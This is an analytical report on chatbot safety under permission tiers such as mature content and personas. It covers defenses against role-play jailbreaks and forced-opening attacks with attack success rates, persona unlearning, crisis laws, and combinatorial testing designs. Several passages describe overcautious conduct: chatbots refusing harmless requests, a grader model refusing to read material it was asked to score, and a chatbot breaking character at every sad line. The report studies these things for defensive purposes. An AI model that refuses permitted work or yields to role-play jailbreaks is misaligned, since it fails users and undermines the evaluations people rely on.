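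The second version also suppresses the persona. The researchers measured how adding the role-play wrapper to a harmful request changed the model's internal state, which gave them a persona direction. They then steered the reply towards refusal and away from the persona. The table shows how often attacks succeeded. The three Mistral rows come from separate setups, so their rates are comparable only within a row.

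| Model and attack | No defense | Refusal strengthened | Persona suppressed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba-7B, role-play | 81.5% | 38.0% | 79.5% | 17.5% |
| Mistral-7B, role-play, first setup | 63.5% | 78.0% | Not given | Not given |
| Mistral-7B, role-play, second setup | 86.0% | Not given | Not given | 51.0% |
| Mistral-7B, stronger persona attack | 97.0% | 77.0% | 96.0% | 5.0% |

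The Falcon-Mamba row starts from a simpler version of the defense, which is why strengthening refusal alone reaches 38.0% there rather than 30.0%. In the two rows with all four figures, suppressing the persona had almost no effect by itself but made strengthening refusal far more effective. The last row comes from a single run.

The combined defense depends on where in the model the researchers measure the persona and refusal directions. In Mistral's accumulated internal state, the two directions had a cosine of 0.76 under the stronger attack. Removing the persona there also removes about 58% (0.76 squared) of the push towards refusal, and attacks succeeded 100% of the time against the combined defense. In the attention output, which is the new information that a layer adds to that state, the cosine was −0.02, so the directions were nearly at a right angle and removing one hardly affected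 the other.

This version of the defense didn't carry over to RWKV-6 or to Zamba2, a hybrid model, so a company would have to develop and calibrate it for each model. The defense also depends on the detector. When the researchers steered Falcon-Mamba towards refusal on every prompt without checking for harm, it refused 86.0% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts. With the detector it refused 12.0%, the same as with no defense.

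That 12.0% is probably optimistic, since the detector was trained on the same kind of prompts. On a harder set of harmless prompts, the basic refusal-strengthening defense raised over-refusal from 32.5% to 46.3%. A simpler rule, which returned a fixed refusal whenever the same detector fired, reached 47.5% and stopped just as many attacks. A company that only wants to block harmful requests may as well use the simpler rule, which also prevents the chatbot from slipping back into character halfway through a refusal.

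A fixed refusal would be a poor answer to a suicidal user. Steering the model out of its role might work better, but these experiments measured only responses to harmful requests. A method that restores refusal may not improve a model's ability to detect a user's despair.

### Training a safe character

Several studies have shown that a cautious persona in the prompt can make a chatbot refuse more often. Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, trained such a persona into the weights instead. They had a language model invent a kind, honest and capable character, then answer several hundred questions from personality and values surveys as that character. They rewrote many of these questions as everyday situations, such as meeting new neighbors, and added 240 refusals of harmful requests in the character's voice. The training data left out the character description, so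 the trained model behaves this way without a special prompt.

For comparison, the researchers trained other copies on the same 240 harmful requests with ordinary refusals, plus enough normal conversation to match the amount of text. The table lists results for ordinary refusal training first and safe-role training second. A forced opening means they began the model's answer with an agreeable sentence, which gets past safeguards that depend on the first few words.

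| Model | Successful attacks | Successful attacks with a forced opening | Harmless requests answered in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 7.7% → 1.8% | 65.1% → 23.3% | 24.4% → 42.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.3% → 8.7% | 42.6% → 16.5% | 30.0% → 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 14.1% → 14.4% | 41.3% → 19.6% | 24.0% → 35.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 20.6% → 21.9% | 17.2% → 28.6% | 26.4% → 42.8% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 0.9% → 3.5% | 6.7% → 1.9% | 56.8% → 66.4% |

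Safe-role training helped the first three models most, and those models had not yet been trained as assistants. The two Instruct models had been, like the models behind commercial chatbots. On one of them, forced-opening attacks succeeded more often after safe-role training than after ordinary refusal training or before any extra training (22.5%). A company with a well-aligned chatbot should therefore not expect gains like Gemma's.

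The results give some support to the idea that a trained character carries over to situations no rule covers. On 520 harmful requests that did not overlap with the training data, Gemma was vulnerable to 16.7% after ordinary refusal training and 2.3% after safe-role training. Safe-role training also protected better against role-play attacks. In one set, attacks succeeded against Llama 30.1% of the time after ordinary training and 13.7% after safe-role training.

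Putting the same character in the prompt worked less well than safe-role training. On LRC-4B, a small model that had learned from an instruction-trained one, the prompt lowered the average attack success rate from 37.2% to 33.0%, while the training lowered it to 18.8%. Pang and colleagues suggest that a role in the prompt has to compete with the attacker's instructions, which are also in the prompt.

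Over-refusal remained high even after safe-role training, with Llama fully answering only 54.0% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. The character's description also says it never offends anyone, which would be a poor fit for a horror writer's chatbot. The study didn't test whether the trained models could still play a villain or a lover when a user had permission to ask for one.

SaRFT instead limits how much safety a model loses when it learns a role. A company could in principle train a safe default character first and then use SaRFT to protect it while teaching new roles, but the combination would need its own test.

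### Removing a dangerous character

A company can try to make a bad character unavailable instead of adding a good one. In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li and colleagues trained models so that prompts could no longer easily bring out a chosen persona. They tried this with sycophantic, hallucinating, impolite, apathetic and evil personas.

Each model first answered the same questions under two instructions, such as one asking for unconditional agreement and one asking for honest support. The difference between its average internal states gave a persona direction. Training then lowered the model's position along that direction when it received the bad instruction, using

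erasure loss = max(0, s_bad − s_good + m)

Here s_bad and s_good are the positions under the two instructions, and m is a safety margin. If s_bad is 9, s_good is 2 and m is 1, training lowers s_bad until it reaches 1. A second loss keeps the rest of the internal state close to what it was under the good instruction, so the model can still answer sensibly.

The scores below are for Llama-3.1-8B, where 100 means a judge saw no trace of the persona. Before training, the model averaged 68.7 on four general ability tests.

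| Persona | Before | After | After, worst of five attempts to revive it | General ability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 3.6 | 100.0 | 75.5 | 65.8 |
| Hallucinating | 13.1 | 93.6 | 70.5 | 63.9 |
| Impolite | 3.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 63.8 |
| Apathetic | 41.2 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 64.3 |

The two personas that came back most easily are both relevant to companion products. A sycophantic partner may agree with a user that life is hopeless, and the training made this persona harder to reach but did not remove it. Without a determined attacker, the training held up well, staying at 94.5 or higher through five turns of conversation.

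High scores can be misleading here, as they were in studies of fine-tuning. In a preliminary test, an older unlearning method scored 73.7 at removing the impolite persona, but the judge could assess only 19 of the model's 250 answers because the model had mostly stopped producing sensible text. Li and colleagues therefore scored the quality of the answers separately. Their own method improved the quality of Llama's answers for three of the four personas in the table, but lowered it from 65.0 to 56.5 for hallucination.

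Because unlearning changes the weights, it affects every permission tier that uses the model. Removing an evil persona could spoil thrillers for all the adults permitted to write them. Removing sycophancy seems better, since a fictional partner can be loving without agreeing to everything, so few people, if any, would lose a legitimate story. But the main experiments didn't measure refusals or crisis recognition, so it isn't known whether a less sycophantic model would also be safer for a suicidal user.

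### Judging the answer instead of the request

Many role-play attacks work by changing what a request appears to be for. Safe-completion training, which Yuan and colleagues used for GPT-5, makes these attacks less effective because it scores the text of the answer. Saying "it's for a story" may make a request for weapon-making instructions look more innocent, but the instructions are just as dangerous.

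OpenAI's earlier method taught models to judge the request. As a result, o3, one of the company's reasoning models, fully answered a technical question about setting off fireworks but refused the same question when it was worded more suspiciously. A model trained on safe completions instead chooses among a full answer, a partial answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers an alternative.

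Failures also became less serious. Yuan and colleagues had people compare answers from two models that differed only in safety training, using 2,000 prompts related to illicit behavior. The reviewers rated a third fewer answers from the model trained on safe completions as clearly unsafe, and found its answers more helpful 53% of the time, against 30% for the other model.

On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could cause moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's, though those two models differ in many other ways. In the controlled comparison, the new method did slightly worse in one area, plainly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, although the additional failures were probably mild.

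Unlike most of the other remedies, this one reduces over-refusal. In fiction, it could let a model write the villain's speech and leave out the working recipe. Its effect on a user in crisis is less clear because the tests didn't cover self-harm.

In a crisis, the chatbot's answer has to be judged in context. When a chatbot playing a romantic partner says "good night", the reply is usually harmless, but it is terrible if the user has just said a goodbye that suggests suicide. The scoring models see the prompt along with the answer, and the helpfulness score gives credit for supporting a user's underlying well-being, so training could reward a chatbot that stops to ask whether the user is safe. The scoring policy would have to require checking for a user's real despair inside a story, and the training conversations would have to include examples of it.

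### Crisis duties in law

Two American states require one of these protections. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), known as SB 243, bars operators from offering a companion chatbot unless they maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline, and operators must publish its details.

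SB 243's crisis duty covers adults as well as minors and has no exception for erotica, role-play or any other content mode. The law exempts video game characters that discuss only the game, unless they can also discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. A studio that switched on explicit chat for an exempt character could therefore bring it under the law, including the crisis duty.

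New York's AI companion law took effect on November 5, 2025. According to the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), an AI companion must have a protocol that makes reasonable efforts to detect and address a user's suicidal thoughts or expressions of self-harm, and it must refer the user to a crisis service. The exclusions listed in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* depend on a product's purpose, such as research or internal business use, and not on the content it allows.

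Neither law settles what to do about words spoken in character. Mondaq's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* points out that New York doesn't define an "expression" of self-harm, or what is "reasonable" beyond a referral to crisis services. If a user's character threatens to die for love, it is unclear whether that counts as an expression of self-harm by the user. A company would take a legal risk by ignoring every such line, but if it posted a hotline number after each one, its users would soon stop reading the notices.

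In New York, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Users can't sue, as Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* explains. In California, people injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. As of early December 2026, there seem to be no publicly reported enforcement actions under either state's crisis rule, so nobody knows how a court would treat a line from a story.

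California has since gone further for children. In September 2026 the governor signed bills that include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). Shorter sessions might help with the very long stories in which warning signs get lost, but limits for children do nothing for an adult in the same situation.

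From July 2027, operators in California must report each year how many crisis referrals they made and how they detect suicidal thoughts. They don't have to estimate how many crises they missed, so an operator whose companion app overlooked most of the despair in its role-play would report fewer referrals.

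## Testing permission tiers as one system

To estimate how many crises its chatbot misses, an operator has to run test conversations in which the operator knows the user is in danger, using the same settings its customers will use. An adult on a companion app may turn on mature content, a custom persona and long-term memory together. A test team short of time will probably test each setting alone rather than all three together.

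Testing settings one at a time misses any failure that needs two of them. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, describes a program whose faulty code runs only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. A tester who changes only the pressure or only the volume won't find the fault. A chatbot could fail in the same way. It might still answer a despairing user as the ordinary assistant when only mature content is enabled, and it might step out of character when only a persona is enabled, because the story has been light. With both enabled, it may treat the user's despair as the next line of a dark romance.

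### Two settings, four conditions

A full test of two on/off settings has four conditions. Let P be the safe-response rate. The first digit after it stands for mature content and the second for the persona, with 1 for on and 0 for off. Then

interaction effect = P11 − P10 − P01 + P00

The table gives invented results for a test of crisis responses with 400 independent conversations in each condition.

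| | Persona off | Persona on |
|---|---|---|
| Mature content off | P00 = 96% | P01 = 91% |
| Mature content on | P10 = 94% | P11 = 78% |

Mature content alone lowers the chatbot's score by 2 points, and the persona alone lowers it by 5. If the effects added up, the chatbot would score 89% with both. It scores 78%, so the interaction effect is −11 points. The persona lowers the score by 5 points when mature content is off and by 16 when it is on. A company that accepts drops of up to 5 points would have approved each setting separately, then sold a tier combining them that scores 18 points lower.

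Chance affects all four rates, so the standard error combines them:

standard error = √(sum of P(1 − P)/n over the four conditions)

With n = 400, the standard error is about 3 points, which gives a 95% interval from about −17 to −5. This calculation assumes that the conversations are independent. If the 400 conversations came from 20 scenarios run 20 times each, the true uncertainty could be considerably larger, because runs of the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together.

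### Why the scale matters

Instead of adding percentage points, the combined effect could be predicted by assuming that each setting multiplies the odds of a safe response (the number of safe responses for each unsafe one). The default odds are 24 to 1. Mature content alone lowers them to 15.7 to 1, and the persona alone lowers them to 10.1 to 1. Applying both reductions gives 6.6 to 1, or about 87% safe, but the observed rate is lower, at 78%, or 3.5 to 1.

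Taking the natural logarithm of the odds turns this multiplication into addition, so the same formula applies:

1.266 − 2.752 − 2.314 + 3.178 ≈ −0.62

The estimated interaction is still negative on the log-odds scale, meaning the two settings together do more damage than their separate effects predict. But the standard error is about 0.39 and the 95% interval runs from about −1.39 to 0.15, so 400 conversations per condition are too few to rule out an interaction of zero. A company would need roughly 1,250 per condition for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size.

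Suppose the chatbot had scored 87% with both settings on. The interaction would then be about −2 percentage points but almost zero in log-odds, so two analysts with the same data could disagree about whether an interaction existed. Percentage points are more useful for a decision about release because they convert directly into numbers of users. At its actual score, the chatbot would fail 220 of 1,000 users in crises like those in the test, rather than the 110 that the separate effects predict. Log-odds are better for comparing models that start from very different rates, since a model already near 0% or 100% has little room to move. Testers should choose the main scale before they see the results.

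### Interactions in real experiments

*SameFact* (2026) reports an experiment of this form. It varied an interface's framing and set of choices, and measured how sensitive the first action of six language models was in each of the four combinations. The interaction was 28.0 points on Mistral, with a 95% interval from 22.8 to 33.4, and 12.1 points on Qwen. On DeepSeek, the interaction calculated from the four published figures is about −24 points.

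Much of this would not show up in averages. On Mistral, changing the set of choices lowered sensitivity by only 4.3 points on average, but it raised sensitivity by 9.7 points under one framing and lowered it by 18.3 under the other. Because the models differed, a company also can't assume that an interaction result will still hold after it replaces the model behind its product.

The closest test of a permission tier examined a protective setting. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 32,555 conversations between 18 chatbots and an AI model playing teenagers. In about half, the researchers used a system prompt to tell the chatbot that the user was 13 to 17 and that it should put safety first and avoid romance and emotional dependence. The simulated teenager accepted outside help in some conversations and declined it in matched ones.

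When teenagers declined a chatbot's offer of help, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 percentage points without the teen prompt but only 1.6 with it, an interaction of about +16 points in the safe-response rate. The prompt had much less effect when teenagers pushed back on a chatbot's refusal to diagnose their mental health. Pushing back raised failures by 11.8 points without the prompt and 9.9 with it. The comparisons include only chatbots that had already offered help or set a limit, so they may cover somewhat different conversations with and without the prompt.

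The prompt's overall effect was just as uneven. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, and failures on romantic or sexual boundaries from 26% to 5%, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. Making a tier stricter about romance can evidently leave crisis recognition no better. The prompt told chatbots to direct teenagers in immediate danger to crisis support, but a chatbot can't follow that instruction if it doesn't detect the danger.

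### Ten switches, six configurations

Each added on/off setting doubles the number of combinations to test. Ten settings give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and testing each one with 400 conversations would take 409,600 conversations for a single protected topic.

A much smaller set can still include every pair of values. Ten settings form 45 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of on and off, or 180 in all. Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, describe a construction that fits all 180 into six configurations:

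| Configuration | Settings switched on |
|---|---|
| A | None |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 |
| D | 1, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 |
| E | 2, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10 |
| F | 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 |

Each setting is on in exactly three of the five configurations from B to F. Any two groups of three chosen from five overlap, so every pair of settings is on together in at least one configuration. No two settings are on in the same three configurations, so each is also on at least once while the other is off. Both are off in configuration A. Six configurations can cover these four combinations for every pair among at most ten settings, and an eleventh setting would require a seventh configuration.

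Such a set is called a covering array. For ten settings, 12 configurations are enough to cover every group of three, and 24 cover every group of four.

The case for testing small groups comes from studies of ordinary software. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors cause most failures, and that progressively fewer failures need three or more. In a NASA database that Kuhn and colleagues describe, 67% of the failures needed only a single value to trigger them. Testing every pair of values would have caught 93%, and every triple 98%. But they warn that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% or more of the faults in some systems. No comparable count seems to exist for chatbots. In the role-play experiment with eight combinations, harmful compliance was highest when the persona, scenario and output rules were all present, so testing only pairs could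 well miss the worst case.

Covering a pair once also doesn't measure its effect. Let setting 1 be mature content and setting 2 the persona. Of these two settings, configurations B and C have both on, D has only mature content, E has only the persona, and A and F have neither. These are the same four combinations as in the earlier test, but D also has settings 4, 5, 7, 8 and 10 on, any of which could have changed the result. Six average scores can't determine the 56 unknowns in a model with a baseline, ten separate effects and 45 pair interactions. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that combinatorial methods aim for coverage and don't model how interactions affect behavior.

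Protective settings can also hide a fault. Setting 3 is on in both B and C, the only configurations that combine mature content with the persona. If setting 3 is a crisis filter, none of the six configurations tests that combination with the filter off.

Kacker, Kuhn and colleagues' *Combinatorial Testing for Software Used in Metrology* (2012) describes a way around this. Testers can cover every pair of the ten settings and test a related group of four more thoroughly. For a companion app, the group might be mature content, persona, memory and the crisis filter. Covering all combinations of those four takes at least 16 configurations, far fewer than the 1,024 for all ten. To estimate an interaction, testers would then run a balanced experiment on any suspicious pair, holding every other setting fixed.

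If setting 10 is the teen tier, no user should have it together with mature content, which rules out configuration D. But deleting D would also remove the only test in which settings 4 and 8 are both on. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) observes that testers often deal with forbidden combinations by patching a set designed without them. Building a new set that respects the restriction is safer. The forbidden pair still needs its own test, in which someone tries to turn on mature content in a teenager's account, because an access failure could allow that combination.

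The guarantee also depends on how testers define a setting, as *M³-Test* (2026) points out for models that answer questions about images. If "persona" is defined only as on or off, a gentle librarian and a jealous lover have the same value, so a test with the librarian counts as covering both. *M³-Test* therefore judges a reduced test set by the failures it exposes rather than by its coverage, which seems right for chatbots too.

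Unlike ordinary software, a chatbot can pass a test once and fail it the next time. In the invented example, a single conversation with both settings on would pass 78% of the time. Each of the six configurations therefore needs many test conversations, and a failure rate clearly above the default 4% would signal a problem.

Safety researchers already use combinatorial methods on prompts. *ASTRAL* (2025) generates tests that combine categories of harm, writing styles and persuasion techniques. The NIST guide distinguishes this kind of input testing from configuration testing, and notes that testers can do both by running the same set of varied inputs against every configuration. A permission tier needs both, so that inputs such as a despairing message are tested under each permission setting.

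### Keeping everything else the same

A spillover test should change only the permission, but outside testers may not know when the model version changes too. Liao and colleagues point out that companies update companion products without public version numbers. A tester who runs all default conversations in May and all mature-content ones in June could mistake the effects of a silent update for spillover. Alternating between the two conditions on the same days would spread those effects across both.

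The same model can get different scores on the same test. When Fraser and colleagues repeated their safety test five times on identical models, the results varied enough to affect how a researcher might interpret them, especially after fine-tuning. An easy way to check for this variation is to run the default condition twice. If the two default scores differ by 3 points, a 3-point change with the permission on is little evidence that the permission had an effect. A company that grants the permission through training also needs to test several copies trained with it and several trained without it.

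Testers should confirm that the permission works. If the chatbot still refuses to write the love scene with mature content on, testers can't conclude from an unchanged crisis score that unlocking mature content leaves its crisis responses unaffected.

Every condition should use the same crisis scenarios and the same questions on unrelated topics such as weapons. Mock and colleagues ran each conversation up to a chosen point, copied it, and continued the copies with different replies from the teenager. A permission test could use the same method, switching on mature content at the point where the copies separate. This isolates the setting's immediate effect but misses any harm that builds up over time. To measure that harm, the permission has to be on from the first message, with an artificial user who follows the same plan and responds to whatever the chatbot writes. A thorough test would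 use both designs.

Testers also have to count every conversation from the start, including those in which the chatbot never reaches the planned point. Mock and colleagues could compare accepting help with declining it only when a chatbot had offered help. In a permission test, that comparison would exclude a chatbot that stopped offering help when the permission was on, so the score would miss its failures.

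It is hard to choose the right length for a test conversation. Liao and colleagues chose 20 turns because most of their pilot conversations had settled into a pattern by about turn 15. Mock and colleagues allowed up to 20 exchanges. Both are much shorter than a romance that lasts for weeks. Testers could give the chatbot a long prewritten story, the same one in every condition, and begin the test where the story ends. The story should contain clues about the user's life, some of them early enough that the chatbot may have lost them.

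The instructions given to human or AI testers need the same care. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave an AI attacker 45 versions of its instructions and ran 22,500 attacks on five models, keeping the attacker and method fixed. Instructions with examples of harm led to more successful attacks, and instructions that defined the harm led to fewer. If a company gives its adult-tier testers examples of romantic manipulation and its default-tier testers a definition, the adult tier may look worse only because the instructions differed. Publishing the instructions would let others check for this effect.

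### With and without the outer safeguards

The company should run the experiment twice, once on the model alone and once on the finished product. Suppose a crisis router corrects three quarters of the failures in each condition of the invented example. The product would then score 99% by default, 98.5% with mature content, 97.75% with the persona and 94.5% with both. The interaction would shrink from −11 points to about −3. Users would be much better off, but if the company tested only the product, it could easily miss the fault in the model, which would reappear whenever the router failed.

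Testing only the model, by contrast, can't detect missing alerts like those in ChatGPT for Teens, or a filter that never switches on.

Outsiders can usually test only the product. Companies publish reports called system cards with new models. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) identified 56 safety claims in parts of the system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Researchers could test 29 by prompting, but six of the other 27 concerned a component or configuration in isolation from the deployed system. Companies therefore need to test the bare model themselves or give outside testers access to it.

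### Checking the grader

An AI grader that misunderstands fiction can make spillover appear where there is none. Suppose a chatbot handles 90% of crises safely whether or not the role-play permission is on. The grader wrongly fails 2% of its safe responses in ordinary chat and 10% in role-play, where a safe answer may be partly in character. The measured safety rate would then be about 88% in ordinary chat and 81% in role-play, a false drop of 7 points. People should check the grader's accuracy separately in every condition, including the one with all the settings on.

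A grader's high overall agreement with human reviewers isn't enough to show that it judges the quality of replies well. In a study by Mock and colleagues, ten clinicians reviewed 30 conversations, and the chosen grader matched their majority view on 91% of the judgments where at least two clinicians agreed. Most of those judgments were about whether a criterion applied at all. On the 58 about the quality of a relevant reply, agreement was 0.66, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

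Different graders may also measure different things. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that a classifier for harmful content and a grader for refusals did not agree. Grading rules for crises have to state what counts as noticing the danger and as suitable help.

A model used as a grader can also refuse to read what it is meant to score. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which scored the replies for *SAFE-Teen*, refused to read the chatbots' written reasoning, so the researchers used an earlier model for that part. If a grader refused to read explicit scenes, scores would be missing mainly from tests with mature content turned on. Testers should report the missing scores and have people grade those replies.

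The grader failed 66% of replies when the chatbot missed a risk in its reasoning, 58% when it noticed the risk but didn't plan every required step, and 14% when it noticed the risk and planned them all. The cases in which a chatbot noticed the risk may have been easier, so these figures don't prove that better planning would fix the replies. But they suggest that a company should find out whether a permission makes its model overlook a crisis or decide not to act on one, since each problem would need different training.

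The same test should measure over-refusal. A chatbot could score perfectly on the crisis cases by breaking character at every sad line, which would spoil the product for adults who aren't in danger. The test set therefore needs matched tragic stories from users who are in danger and users who aren't. Testers would report how often the chatbot interrupts each group, and whether it asks a brief question or ends the scene.

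### Deciding how much loss is acceptable

Before seeing any results, the company should write down the largest loss it will accept, called a margin. The permission passes only if

estimated spillover − 1.96 × standard error > −margin

In the invented example, unlocking mature content alone lowered the crisis score by 2 points, with a 95% interval from about −5 to +1. If the test allows a loss of at most 3 points, the permission fails, because the data are compatible with a loss of nearly 5. A company might still report that nothing had changed, because the interval includes zero and the loss therefore isn't statistically significant.

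Requiring a margin gives companies a reason to run larger tests, because fewer conversations widen the confidence interval and make approval harder. If approval only required finding "no significant difference," a smaller test would make it easier. For a harmless permission and a default score of 96%, a company would need about 1,500 conversations per condition to have an 80% chance of meeting a 2-point margin.

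No calculation can determine how much loss is acceptable. OpenAI estimates that 1,500 in every million weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If their conversations were as hard as the test, a 2-point loss would mean about 30 more of them getting an unsafe response. A company should be able to defend that number to someone outside the launch team. It should also apply the margin to the whole tier as sold, because approving settings one by one would let small permitted losses add up or reinforce each other.

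### What current evaluations leave out

The table compares this protocol with OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) and two outside evaluations.

| Requirement | OpenAI's August card | Mock and colleagues | Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model with a permission on and off | No, compares model versions | Partly, turns a teen-safety prompt on and off | No, compares products |
| Matched conversations | Same tests for each model | Same scenarios, with branches that share a history | Same six users at two stages of crisis |
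| Long conversations | Yes, with adversarial artificial users | Up to 20 exchanges | 20 turns |
| System-level safeguards | Off in the main content tests | Models tested through APIs | On, as in the public products |
| Human check of grading | None reported with the scores | 30 conversations | Experts reviewed the definitions |
| Over-refusal | Not reported with these scores | Not measured | Not measured |
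| Acceptable loss fixed in advance | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| Monitoring after release | Yes | No | No |

OpenAI's card benefits from the company's ability to test a model without its filters and then monitor real use, which outsiders can't easily do. But the card calls two models comparable when it finds no statistically significant difference, and a small test is less likely to find one. It also doesn't report scores with a permission on and off. The closest comparison in OpenAI's cards is its reassurance about GPT-5.2 Instant's looser handling of sexual text, which didn't address crises.

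A company can't find spillover into a subject it doesn't test. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company created its tests for emotional reliance and mental health in October 2025. An earlier permission change could have affected the chatbot's behavior in both areas without appearing in those scores.

Outside researchers already use parts of the right design. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026) tested all eight combinations of three factors, including whether a conversation had one turn or several, but those factors describe the conversation, not the product's settings. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared three OpenAI models using ten-turn conversations written by a clinical psychologist, so it measured general changes between models. Mock and colleagues come closest to the right design. Repeating their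 study with a mature-content permission in place of the teen prompt would directly answer much of the question.

### Cost, realism and rare events

The conversations needed to test every release are affordable. Testing four conditions with 400 conversations each takes 1,600, fewer than the about 1,800 that Mock and colleagues ran for each of their 18 chatbots. A first check of ten settings in six configurations would take 2,400. Clinicians' time costs more, and *SAFE-Teen* needed twelve clinicians to write scenarios and refine the criteria. Most of that work can be reused for the next model, so the first test should be the most expensive. A small developer could start with the two settings its customers combine most often.

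Simulated users are a more serious problem. Clinicians rated the artificial teenager in *SAFE-Teen* very realistic in 7 of 12 assessments and mostly realistic in the other 5, but no actual teenagers checked its messages. Comparing two conditions cancels out flaws that affect both equally, but not flaws tied to the permission. For example, an artificial user built on a cautious model may avoid explicit role-play, which would make the stories in the mature-content condition unusually tame.

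Real conversations can fill some of that gap. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used simulations based on ChatGPT traffic to forecast misaligned behavior before release. A similar method could replay consenting adults' role-play with a permission on and off. The recorded user messages wouldn't change with the new replies, so testers would still need artificial users too.

An ordinary sample of conversations contains too few crises to show much about how a chatbot handles them. Testers can instead make every test conversation a crisis, measure the failure rate, and multiply it by an estimate of how often such crises occur. Very rare failures are still hard to measure. If a chatbot passes all of n independent tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, so 300 conversations without a failure can't rule out a rate of 1%. In a September 2026 revision to the alignment section of its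 GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI acknowledged that not observing failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

Monitoring after release can catch some of what the tests miss, but only if the company separates the results by tier. Suppose a chatbot mishandles 4% of crises outside its companion tier and 22% within it, and the tier accounts for one crisis in 50. The combined rate would be 4.4%, and a rise that small could easily be mistaken for noise. Adults who choose the tier may also differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups can't show that the permission caused any difference in failures. A company could instead open the tier in stages, randomly choosing which of the adults who ask for it get access first. It would then compare how many people in each group received unsafe responses, not just the share of crises mishandled, because a permission that encouraged attachment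 could also lead users to bring more crises to the chatbot.
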